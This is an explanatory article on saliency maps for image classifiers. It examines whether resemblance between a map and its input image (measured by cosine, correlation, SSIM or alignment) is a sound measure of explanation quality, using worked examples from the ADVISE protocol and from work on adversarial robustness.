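# Similarity between a saliency map and its input as a measure of explanation quality

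## What saliency maps are, and the claim that a good one resembles its input

A saliency map is an array the size of a model's input that scores each input feature by its importance to the model's output. The input is usually a photograph, and the features are its pixels. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that computes a score for each class ("gazelle", "salt shaker") and returns the class with the highest score. A heat map of the importance scores, shown next to the photograph, gives a viewer some idea of which parts of the picture the classifier's decision depended on.

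People want saliency maps because a network is hard to read directly. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Faithfulness*, say that a printout of a model's weights is more precise than a saliency map, but that people can make sense of only the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, list what people hoped to use such explanations for, including satisfying regulators, debugging a model and checking whether it had learned a bias.

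For most networks and most photographs, nobody knows which pixels mattered, so a saliency map can't be checked against a correct answer. People judged maps by eye instead, and a map that shows a recognizable outline of the photographed object looks better than one that resembles television static. This makes it easy to conclude that a good saliency map resembles its input. Some researchers have measured this resemblance numerically, and any such measure can be called *input-map similarity*.

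### How the main kinds of map work

Write $x$ for the input, $x_i$ for its $i$-th feature and $S_c(x)$ for the score that the network computes for class $c$.

The simplest map is the gradient map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w^T x + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ tells us how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the class score:

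$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

The gradient map measures how much the score would change if a given pixel changed by a tiny amount. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. Computing the whole map takes very little computation because it needs only a single backward pass through the network.

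Gradient × input multiplies the gradient map by the input, feature by feature (the symbol $\odot$ stands for this kind of product):

$$E_{\text{grad}\times\text{input}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient is meant to show how much the pixel contributes to the score. For a linear classifier these contributions are exact, because the score is the sum of the products $x_i w_i$ plus a constant $b$. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that a pixel with the value 0 gets an importance of 0 whatever its gradient. If 0 stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

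Both of these maps rely on the gradient at one point, which can mislead when the score has levelled off. Suppose that a score depends on a single feature and rises with it up to 1, then stays flat: $S(x) = \min(x, 1)$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0 and so is gradient × input, although this feature is the only thing the score depends on. Integrated gradients deals with the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$, an input that stands for the absence of any features (often an all-black image), to the actual input:

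$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and multiplying by 2 gives an importance of 1, which equals the difference between $S(2)$ and $S(0)$. In general, integrated gradients divides the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline among the pixels, so their importances add up to that difference. The baseline matters a good deal. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a bone fracture that appears as a black line in an X-ray. With a black baseline, integrated gradients marks the fracture as unimportant.

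Guided backpropagation alters the calculation of the gradient itself. Backpropagation is the procedure that computes gradients by sending a signal from the class score back through the network, layer by layer. Most image classifiers contain ReLUs, units that pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. On the way back, an ordinary gradient signal $R$ stops at every ReLU whose input $X$ was not positive. Guided backpropagation also stops the signal wherever the signal itself is negative:

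$$R_{\text{below}} = R_{\text{above}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[X > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{above}} > 0]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation identifies which pixels raise the score through paths on which the backward signal stays positive at every ReLU. DeconvNet, an older method, applies the condition on the backward signal but not the one on the unit's input.

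SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times over, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} E(x + g_j), \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

SmoothGrad shows which pixels matter on average across slightly different versions of the image. The map $E$ inside the sum is normally the gradient map, but any of the others can be used. Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change in the resulting maps beyond 50 copies of the image.

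Grad-CAM produces a coarser heat map of image regions. It uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer, where each unit corresponds to a patch of the image rather than a single pixel. To get pixel-level detail, users can multiply the heat map by a guided-backpropagation map, a combination called Guided Grad-CAM.

### Fidelity and plausibility

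Fidelity, which many researchers call faithfulness, is how accurately a map describes what the model computes. In *Does the Explanation Satisfy Your Needs?*, Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022) survey the properties that researchers ask of explanations and find many competing formulas for fidelity. For maps, most of these formulas penalise either leaving out a feature that the model relies on or marking one that it ignores. Boggust and colleagues doubt that fidelity is useful as a single goal, because every saliency method discards information about the model to be readable. They think it is better to ask which aspects of the model a given method preserves.

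Plausibility is how convincing a map looks to a person, whether or not it has fidelity.

Plausibility and fidelity often differ in everyday explanations. Suppose a man arrives late at work and blames the traffic. His colleagues believe him because they sat in the same jam, but he actually overslept and would have been late even on an empty road. His explanation is plausible but has no fidelity. If he had been late because he stopped to help a stranger catch an escaped parrot, the true explanation would have been less plausible than blaming the traffic.

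Suppose a classifier recognises gazelles by the dry grass around them, because nearly all the gazelles in its training photographs stood in dry grass. A saliency map that traced the animal would convince most viewers, even though it would misrepresent how the classifier works. Many people would take the correct map, which highlights the grass, for a failure of the method.

### The claim and three readings of it

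The claim is that the more a saliency map resembles its input, the better it is as an explanation. Both "better" and "resembles" can mean several things, so it helps to separate these meanings before looking at the evidence.

Gradient, integrated-gradients and guided-backpropagation maps can all be computed for the same trained network and the same photograph of a bird. On one reading of the claim, the more closely one of these maps resembles the photograph, the more accurately it explains the network. Since the network and photograph are fixed, any difference in similarity comes from the method.

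Similarity can also rank networks when the saliency method is held fixed. On this view, gradient maps better explain a network whose gradient map looks more like the photograph. Chen and colleagues include a version of this idea in their survey, a measure called *alignment*, which they describe as capturing how similar an image is to its own map. They list it under robustness, not fidelity, and treat a closer match as the mark of a more robust explanation, one that stays much the same when the input changes slightly.

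The claim can also mean that similarity predicts which maps viewers will find clear. This version would have to be tested in a study with viewers, and it could be true even if similarity were unrelated to what the network computes. Chen and colleagues note that several papers treat visual clarity as a property of explanations in its own right, and they group it with complexity, the mental effort an explanation demands.

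These readings are easy to confuse because a single experiment can touch on more than one. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained networks in three ways: normally, on images altered to mislead the network (adversarial training), and on such images with an added smoothing step inside the network. They then computed gradient maps and integrated gradients for all three, which compares models under a fixed method. They also gathered evidence about viewers in a study with 65 participants, who perceived the maps from the smoothed networks as more sufficient and more trustworthy. Neither part directly tests the claim. The paper does use SSIM, a standard index of how alike two images are, but only to compare a map with the map for a noisy copy of the same image, not with the input.

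### Why the claim seemed natural

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest gradients to coincide with the object's location in the image. The pixels partly matched that location, but the maps were speckled. Smilkov and colleagues computed one for a photograph of a gazelle and judged its match with the regions a person would pick out to be "rough at best".

The cause of the speckle was uncertain, and Smilkov and colleagues considered three explanations. The network might really depend on pixels scattered across the picture, or the raw gradient might be a poor measure of importance. They favoured the third explanation, that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. To illustrate it, they moved an image gradually towards a copy with so little noise added that a person could not tell the two apart. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but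 the derivatives for a single pixel swung up and down considerably. If these fluctuations cause the speckle, averaging the derivatives should remove it, and SmoothGrad does this averaging.

They had no known answers to check the smoothed maps against, so they compared the maps by eye, as earlier papers had done. One criterion was visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. The other was whether, in a picture containing both a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" highlights the monkey and the map for "spoon" highlights the spoon. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than the plain gradient or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps, but it often failed on images with a uniform background and seemed the weakest at telling two objects apart.

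Smilkov and colleagues chose their settings partly by how well the map resembled the input. They recommended noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's range of pixel values because they judged that this balanced sharpness against keeping the structure of the original image. They also made display choices by eye, such as capping the few extreme values at about the 99th percentile, because otherwise a map could appear almost entirely black.

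This was common in the field. Adebayo and colleagues wrote in 2018 that visual appeal had often guided researchers in proposing new saliency methods. Reviews and teaching material adopted the same vocabulary. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) presents SmoothGrad as a remedy for noisy maps that gives sharper visualisations, and a figure caption in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad's maps as "more aligned with human expectations and more interpretable". Bhusal and colleagues still open their 2026 paper with the complaint about noise, but the qualities they ask of a map are sparsity, stability and faithfulness, not resemblance to the input.

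There was also a more substantial reason than taste to prefer maps that resemble their input. If a network labels a picture "gazelle" and the map for that label shows the outline of a gazelle, it seems to follow that the network used the gazelle. An early experiment gave this inference some support. Simonyan and colleagues used gradient maps to find objects in photographs, with a network trained only on image labels, not on object locations. They took the highest-scoring 5 per cent of pixels as samples of the object and the lowest-scoring 30 per cent as samples of the background, and a colour-based segmentation program filled in the rest. In the localisation contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a large image-recognition competition, the method had an error rate of 46.4 per cent, counting the network's five best guesses for each image. The winner, which was trained on object locations,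 had 29.9 per cent. The group's own 2012 entry was also trained on locations, but did worse than the gradient maps on the same dataset, with 50.0 per cent.

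## How resemblance to the input is measured and used as a score

A researcher can measure how closely a saliency map resembles its input image by writing the image and the map as lists of numbers, $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and $E_1, \dots, E_N$, and comparing the lists with a formula. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects the formulas common in research on explanations. Most of the works it cites compare one map with another, but the same formulas can compare a map with an image.

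### The formulas

The simplest formula is the inner product, which multiplies each pixel's value by its importance and adds up the results:

$$\langle x, E \rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i E_i$$

The inner product is large when bright pixels have high importance. It also doubles if someone doubles every importance in the map, although the pattern in the map stays the same. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing by the lengths of both lists, where the length $\|x\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values:

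$$\cos(x, E) = \frac{\langle x, E \rangle}{\|x\| \, \|E\|}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the overall scale of either list. Alignment falls between the two formulas, because it divides by the length of the gradient map but not by the length of the image. If every pixel value doubles and the gradient map stays the same, alignment doubles.

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of the two lists after subtracting from each its own average. It therefore ignores the overall brightness of the image as well as the scale. Spearman correlation goes further and replaces every value by its rank. If no two values in a list are equal, it comes to

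$$1 - \frac{6 \sum_{i} d_i^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s rank in the image and its rank in the map. Since only the order counts, a few extreme importances can't dominate the score. The drawback is that a map may contain thousands of pixels with importances close to zero, and Spearman correlation takes their order as seriously as the order of the pixels at the top.

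The results of all four formulas depend on how we treat negative importances, which mark pixels that lower the class score. Take an image with the values (1, 1, 0, 0) and a map with the values (1, −1, 0, 0). The map is nonzero at exactly the two bright pixels, but the Pearson correlation is 0 because their importances have opposite signs. If we take absolute values first, the two lists are identical and the correlation is 1. Taking absolute values discards the direction of each pixel's effect, while keeping the signs makes a pixel with a strong negative effect count as the least important. Adebayo and colleagues computed Spearman correlation both ways when they compared pairs of maps.

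None of these formulas takes account of which pixels are neighbours. We could shuffle the pixels of the image and the map in the same way, until neither showed anything recognisable, and every score would stay the same. SSIM does take account of neighbours, because software normally computes it within small windows and averages the results. For two patches $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\text{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{(2\mu_a \mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

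Here $\mu$ is a patch's average value, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two patches. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Two identical patches score 1. The score falls if the patches differ in brightness or contrast, or if their light and dark parts lie in different places.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that SSIM between two maps is close to 0 if one of them is random noise with no statistical relation to the other. This follows from the covariance in the numerator, so it also applies to a map and an image. A speckled map will therefore score close to 0 whether the speckle is an artefact of the method or the network depends on pixels scattered across the picture.

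Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps using only their edges, ignoring how bright each region is. They summarised each map as a histogram of gradients, which records how strongly and in which direction the brightness changes in each part of the picture, and then computed the Pearson correlation between the two histograms. ("Gradient" here means a change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not a derivative of the class score.)

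A further group of measures comes from research on eye movements, where a saliency map predicts which parts of a picture people will look at. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) borrows them to compare maps from two kinds of explanation. Some of them treat a map as a probability distribution over pixels, so the values must not be negative and must add up to 1. If $p$ is the image and $q$ the map after this rescaling, two common choices are

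$$\text{SIM} = \sum_i \min(p_i, q_i), \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

SIM is the overlap of the two distributions and reaches 1 if they are identical. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and grows the more they differ. It is infinite if the map assigns zero importance to a non-black pixel, even if zero is correct because the model ignores that pixel. People avoid the infinity by adding a tiny constant to the map.

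The formulas use only the image and the map, so the model affects the score only through the map. None of them measures whether the map describes the model correctly.

### Changing the pixel values without changing the model

The score also depends on how a computer stores the picture. Consider an image of four pixels with the values (0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1), where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a classifier that computes

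$$S(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_4$$

The gradient map is (3, 2, 0, 1), and the score for this image is 4.2. For a linear classifier, the gradient map shows exactly how the score responds to each pixel.

Many programs subtract a constant from the pixels before the network receives them. If we subtract 0.5, mid-grey becomes 0 and the image becomes (0.4, 0.2, −0.2, −0.4). If we also add 3 to the classifier's formula, every picture gets the same score as before.

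Some programs also standardise each pixel separately, dividing it by how much it varies across the training images. Suppose the four divisors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. Multiplying each weight by its pixel's divisor compensates for this too, and changes the gradient map to (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0.5). The classifier still computes 4.2 for this picture and gives the same output as the original classifier for every other picture.

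| How the pixels are stored | Image | Gradient map | Inner product | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black is 0 | (0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1) | (3, 2, 0, 1) | 4.2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Mid-grey is 0 | (0.4, 0.2, −0.2, −0.4) | (3, 2, 0, 1) | 1.2 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Each pixel standardised | (4, 1, −1, −0.8) | (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0.5) | 1.2 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

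(For SSIM, the table treats the four pixels as a single window, rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and leaves out the small constants.)

Moving the zero point nearly halves the cosine and reduces SSIM to 0. Pearson and Spearman correlation stay the same because adding a constant to every pixel does not affect them, but both drop sharply when each pixel has its own scale. SIM is 0.83 in the first row and meaningless in the other two, where some pixels are negative. KL is infinite even in the first row because the map correctly gives the third pixel an importance of 0.

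Storing the image as a negative, with black as 1 and white as 0, reverses its pixel values and the sign of the gradient. The absolute gradient map stays the same, so its Pearson correlation with the image changes from 0.85 to −0.85.

Researchers had already used a constant shift of the input to test saliency maps themselves. According to Subhash and colleagues, Kindermans and co-workers reasoned in 2017 that if the shift doesn't change the model's output, it shouldn't change the explanation either. The gradient map in the example passes this test because it is (3, 2, 0, 1) before and after the shift, but the cosine between the map and the image fails because it changes.

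If a study stores all its pictures in the same way, its scores are comparable with each other, but the ranking may still depend on the convention. Take a second classifier, $S(x) = 2x_1 - x_3 - x_4$, with the gradient map (2, 0, −1, −1). If black is 0, the map's cosine with the image is 0.48, compared with 0.95 for the first classifier. If mid-grey is 0, the second classifier scores 0.90 and the first 0.51. The choice of convention reverses which classifier appears to have the better explanation, although it has no effect on what either classifier computes.

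### Who uses these scores

Subhash and colleagues name two works that compare an explanation with its own input, both about robustness. Etmann and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, used the inner product to define alignment. They wanted to explain why the gradient maps of networks that resist adversarial changes look more like the input photographs.

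Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, measured the resemblance between image and map with the cosine and made it a training objective. Their goal was attributional robustness, meaning that small changes in the image don't greatly change the map. They proved an upper limit on a map's vulnerability to such changes, which depends on the spatial correlation between image and map, and trained networks to lower that limit.

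The choice of distance formula made a large difference. A supplementary experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, measured how many of the highest-scoring pixels stayed in place when the maps were attacked. The overlap was 91 per cent for a network trained with cosine distance and 68 per cent for one trained with Euclidean distance. The cosine-trained network classified slightly fewer normal images correctly, 89.2 per cent against 91.7. The overlap measures how stable the maps are, not how accurately they describe the network.

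Other researchers treated the resemblance as a sign that the model is robust. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) uses alignment to train more robust classifiers. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) compares maps by eye. Those from its new training method looked less noisy and matched the original images better, which the paper counts as further support for the method.

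Fidelity scores usually compare the map with something other than the image. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the automatic measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. One influential group in the online version of the catalogue, hosted by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), contains measures that change parts of the input and record how the model's output responds. Several then compute a Pearson correlation between the response and the importances in the map. This is the same formula as before, but with the model's behaviour in place of the image, so a high score is at least some evidence about the model.

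Many papers that report SSIM for saliency maps use it to compare one map with another. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) does this to test whether quantisation, which stores a network's weights less precisely to save memory, alters the network's explanations. *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography* (2026) compares a classifier's maps for breast X-rays with its maps for copies that another network had compressed and rebuilt. With one family of compression networks, the classifier's decisions barely changed, but SSIM between the maps was only 0.59 to 0.76. Adebayo and colleagues likewise compared maps from trained and randomised models. These comparisons all measure how much a map changes when the model or the input changes, so two maps can score high even if neither resembles the input.

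SSIM can also measure how much of a picture is visible. In *IDGI*, Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023) started with a blurred photograph and, over 25 steps, restored the pixels that a saliency map ranked highest. At each step they checked whether the network recognised the object. A map does well if the network recognises the object while most of the picture is still blurred.

Earlier versions of the test measured how much of the picture was visible by the size of the compressed image file. Yang and colleagues instead compared the partly restored picture with the original using MS-SSIM, which computes SSIM at several resolutions. They preferred it because it spread the pictures more evenly along the scale. MS-SSIM is only the horizontal axis of a graph, and the network's accuracy is the vertical axis, so a map doesn't score higher merely by making the picture more complete.

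The choice of axis affects which method scores best. Yang and colleagues tested both file size and MS-SSIM on eleven networks. The methods they compared included integrated gradients and a variant whose path starts from a blurred image instead of a black one. With file size, the variant had a better accuracy curve than ordinary integrated gradients on all eleven networks. With MS-SSIM, ordinary integrated gradients did better on seven, though by only 0.001 on one of them.

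### ADVISE and the mask of ones

In one case, resemblance to the input directly raises a map's grade as an explanation. *ADVISE* (Dehshibi, Ashtari-Majlan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a saliency method of the same name and a protocol for grading saliency methods. Like Grad-CAM, the ADVISE method builds a heat map from the last convolutional layer, but it first groups the layer's units by how their gradients are distributed.

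The protocol treats the map as a mask. It multiplies the image $I$ by the map $E$, pixel by pixel, to get a masked image $\tilde{I} = I \odot E$, in which regions of low importance are dark. This step was not new. *GAM* (2021), for example, uses the same product for a measure called average drop, which is the loss of confidence when the network receives the masked image instead of the original. If $y$ is the network's score for the predicted class on the original image and $o$ its score for that class on the masked one, the average drop for a single image is

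$$\text{AD} = \frac{\max(0,\, y - o)}{y}$$

To this, Dehshibi and colleagues added three comparisons between the masked image and the original. The first is SSIM. FSIM, the feature similarity index, compares where the two pictures have distinct features such as edges. MSE, the mean squared error, averages the squared differences between their pixels. A final score called AVX, for "average explainability", is the harmonic mean of the four quantities, after turning AD and MSE around so that higher is always better:

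$$\text{AVX} = 4 \left( \frac{1}{1 - \text{AD}} + \frac{1}{\text{SSIM}} + \frac{1}{\text{FSIM}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{MSE}} \right)^{-1}$$

Dehshibi and colleagues computed it for 3,000 photographs from ImageNet and four networks. On a network called ResNet50, ADVISE scored 0.31 and Grad-CAM 0.23. The last row of this table is a calculation, not one of their results:

| Map (ResNet50) | AD (lower is better) | SSIM | FSIM | MSE (lower is better) | AVX |
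|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVISE | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Every value equal to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the map equals 1 everywhere, multiplying the image by it leaves the image unchanged, so the network's confidence doesn't drop and AD is 0. An image compared with itself has an SSIM of 1, an FSIM of 1 and an MSE of 0. AVX is therefore $4 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1$, the highest possible value and more than three times ADVISE's score. Yet this map explains nothing, because it is the same for every network and every photograph.

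The protocol includes two checks, but neither penalizes a map of ones. The first tests whether the predicted class is still among the network's top five predictions for the masked image. A map of ones leaves the image unchanged, so it passes. The second tests whether the maps for the two most likely classes differ. A map of ones would be identical for both, but the penalty applies only if the masked image fails the first check, so the second never affects this map's score. The milder form of the penalty multiplies all four quantities by a number no greater than 1. This lowers SSIM and FSIM as intended, but it also lowers AD and MSE, for which lower is better.

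The mask of ones is an extreme case, but resemblance to the input also affects how AVX ranks realistic maps. As a rough estimate, putting the table's average values into the formula gives 0.35 for ADVISE and 0.25 for Grad-CAM. (These differ slightly from the published scores, as expected if AVX was computed for each image before averaging.) If Grad-CAM had ADVISE's average drop and kept its other values, its score would rise by only 0.002. With ADVISE's SSIM instead, it would rise by 0.07, about three quarters of the gap. SSIM has more influence because it is the smallest term, and a harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest term. ADVISE therefore outscores Grad-CAM mostly because it leaves the photograph more intact.

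Dehshibi and colleagues also used AVX to compare networks. They concluded that Xception, the most accurate classifier of the four, did worse at visual explanation, with AVX scores of 0.24 for ADVISE and 0.10 for Grad-CAM. Xception's masked images lost more of the original, with an MSE of 0.59 for Grad-CAM against 0.24 on ResNet50, and its average drop was larger. A network that concentrates on a small part of the picture could produce this result even if its maps were perfectly accurate.

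Dehshibi and colleagues assumed that a well-trained network relies on the object itself, but AVX doesn't give higher scores to maps that isolate the object. A map that keeps a gazelle and blacks out the grass and sky has a lower SSIM than one that keeps the whole scene, because everything a map removes lowers its SSIM.

### What a penalty for large maps would repair

One remedy is to penalize maps that cover too much of the image, for example by multiplying AVX by one minus the map's average value. The mask of ones would then score 0. A similar penalty would also help average drop, where the mask of ones gets the best possible score because the network loses no confidence.

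*Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses a score that takes size into account. It finds the smallest rectangle that contains the most important pixels, enlarges that part of the picture and classifies it with the network. The score combines the rectangle's share of the image with the probability the network gives the class, so a larger rectangle scores as well as a smaller one only if the network is more confident. The score never compares the rectangle with the original picture.

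For a similarity score, a size penalty would leave the main problem in place. Suppose that every map has to keep exactly a tenth of the pixels and black out the rest. In a greyscale image with $N$ pixels, the mean squared error is then

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \text{ removed}} I_i^2$$

A map that keeps a tenth of the input's pixels differs least from the input when it keeps the brightest tenth. Choosing those pixels requires no knowledge of the network. If a gazelle stands in the shade under a bright sky, the best-scoring map shows a piece of sky, even if the network recognises the animal by its horns.

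A size penalty would also create an error, because some correct maps are large. For the classifier that recognises gazelles by dry grass, an accurate map may have to cover half the photograph, but the penalty would favour a small map of the animal. Map size can distort scores based on the network's response, too. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with another saliency method by masking the input and by removing and restoring pixels. Grad-CAM did better on every measure, which the paper attributes to how sparse the maps were.

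## Evidence in favour from linear and adversarially robust classifiers

The best evidence for input-map similarity comes from classifiers that resist adversarial changes. An adversarial change is an alteration to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a network choose the wrong class. Adversarial training makes a network harder to mislead in this way. For each training image $x$ with correct class $y$, a program searches an allowed set $\Delta$ for the alteration $\delta$ that increases the network's error the most, and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered image:

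$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y; \theta) \Big]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) mapped the gradient of the loss, rather than of a class score, for adversarially trained networks. They found that these maps showed the structure of the photograph and were much closer to human perception than the speckled maps of ordinary networks.

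Their explanation was that people don't react to tiny changes in pixel values. A network that learns to ignore such changes can't rely on patterns too faint for people to see, so it has to use ones that people also use. They illustrated the difference with an artificial classification task. One feature matches the correct label (+1 or −1) 95 per cent of the time. Suppose there are also 10,000 weak features, each mostly noise with a variance of 1, but leaning towards the label by 0.03 on average. A classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99 per cent of the time, because the noise cancels out. An adversary who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label reverses the average, and accuracy drops below 1 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the adversary.

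Both classifiers are linear, so their gradient maps are their weights. One map spreads importance evenly over 10,000 faint features, and the other has a single bright spot. The second is easier to read, but each map describes its classifier exactly. Adversarial training can therefore produce a clearer map by changing what the classifier relies on, even if the old map was accurate for the old classifier.

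### Why alignment equals robustness for a linear classifier

In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues looked for a mathematical reason for the resemblance. They defined the adversarial robustness of a classifier $F$ at an input $x$ as the length of the smallest change $e$ that alters the predicted class:

$$\rho(x) = \inf \{ \|e\| : F(x + e) \neq F(x) \}$$

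The correct class doesn't appear in this definition, so a classifier can be robust and wrong. Alignment compares the input with the gradient map:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla S(x) \rangle|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|}$$

Take a classifier with two classes that computes the score $S(x) = \langle x, z \rangle$ for some fixed weights $z$ and chooses the class by the sign of the score. To change the class, an alteration has to push the score past zero, so it must change the score by at least $|\langle x, z \rangle|$. An alteration of a given length changes the score most if it runs parallel to $z$, and the change is then $\|e\| \, \|z\|$. The shortest alteration that reaches zero therefore has the length $|\langle x, z \rangle| / \|z\|$. Since the gradient of the score is $z$, this is also the alignment:

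$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z \rangle|}{\|z\|} = \alpha(x)$$

For an image of two pixels with the values (3, 4), three such classifiers give these results:

| Weights, and so gradient map | Score | Length of the map | Alignment and robustness | Nearest point with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25 | 5 | 5 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 | (0, 4) |
| (2, −1) | 2 | 2.24 | 0.89 | (2.2, 4.4) |

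The first classifier's map is identical to the image, and no linear classifier of this kind can be more robust at that point. The third classifier's map looks least like the image, and a shift of only 0.89 moves the image to the class boundary.

The equality depends on the classifier having no bias, the constant that most classifiers add to the score. With a bias $b$, robustness becomes $|\langle x, z \rangle + b| / \|z\|$ while alignment stays the same. For example, giving the second classifier a bias of −2.9 lowers both its score for the image and its robustness from 3 to 0.1, but its alignment is still 3.

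Etmann and colleagues offered two ways to reconnect robustness and alignment. First, robustness can't exceed $\alpha(x) + |b| / \|z\|$, though this limit is 5.9 in the example and so isn't very informative. Second, robustness at $x$ equals alignment at a shifted point, here (0.1, 4). The shift has the same effect as changing which shade of grey a program stores as zero. Robustness doesn't depend on that choice, but alignment gives the distance to the boundary only if the boundary passes through the image whose pixels are all zero.

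### From linear classifiers to networks

A network of ReLUs isn't linear, but without biases it has a property that is enough for a similar result. If we double the input, every unit's output doubles, and so does every class score. By a theorem of Euler's, a function that scales in this way satisfies

$$S_i(x) = \langle x, \nabla S_i(x) \rangle$$

With more than two classes, the decision depends on the differences between scores. If $i$ is the predicted class and $j$ a rival, the network changes its decision when $S_i - S_j$ reaches zero. Etmann and colleagues estimated the distance to this point by treating the network as linear around $x$ and taking the closest rival:

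$$\tilde\rho(x) = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{S_i(x) - S_j(x)}{\|\nabla S_i(x) - \nabla S_j(x)\|}$$

In a network without biases, the numerator equals the inner product of $x$ with $\nabla S_i - \nabla S_j$, by Euler's theorem. The estimate is then the alignment between $x$ and the difference of two gradient maps, which shows what separates the predicted class from its closest rival. The ordinary map for the predicted class is less closely tied to the decision, since adding the same term to all class scores can change every gradient map without changing any decision.

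Most networks do have biases. For these, Etmann and colleagues proved that a class score splits into two parts:

$$S_i(x) = \langle x, \nabla S_i(x) \rangle + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial S_i(x)}{\partial b_k}$$

The second part stays constant as long as the same ReLUs are active. Write $g^\dagger$ for the difference map, $g$ for the ordinary map, $\beta^\dagger$ for the difference between the two classes' constant parts, and a bar for a map rescaled to length 1. Then

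$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + \|x\| \cdot \|\bar g^\dagger - \bar g\| + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}$$

If the last two terms are small, a very robust network must have high alignment, but if they are large, it can have a saliency map that barely resembles the image. The inequality gives a bound in only one direction, so high alignment doesn't guarantee robustness.

### The experiments on MNIST and ImageNet

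To test the relation, Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness. They added a penalty to the loss, proportional to the squared length of its gradient with respect to the input, and varied its strength $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) + \lambda \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\|^2$$

They trained 16 networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with $\lambda$ between 10 and 180,000. For ImageNet, they took a pre-trained ResNet50 and trained it further with $\lambda$ from $10^4$ to $10^7$. They then estimated each network's robustness by attacking 1,000 images with three programs, and computed $\tilde\rho$.

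Median alignment rose with median robustness throughout the range on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off among the most robust networks. All the estimates of robustness showed the same general trend, so it doesn't seem to be an artefact of a particular attack.

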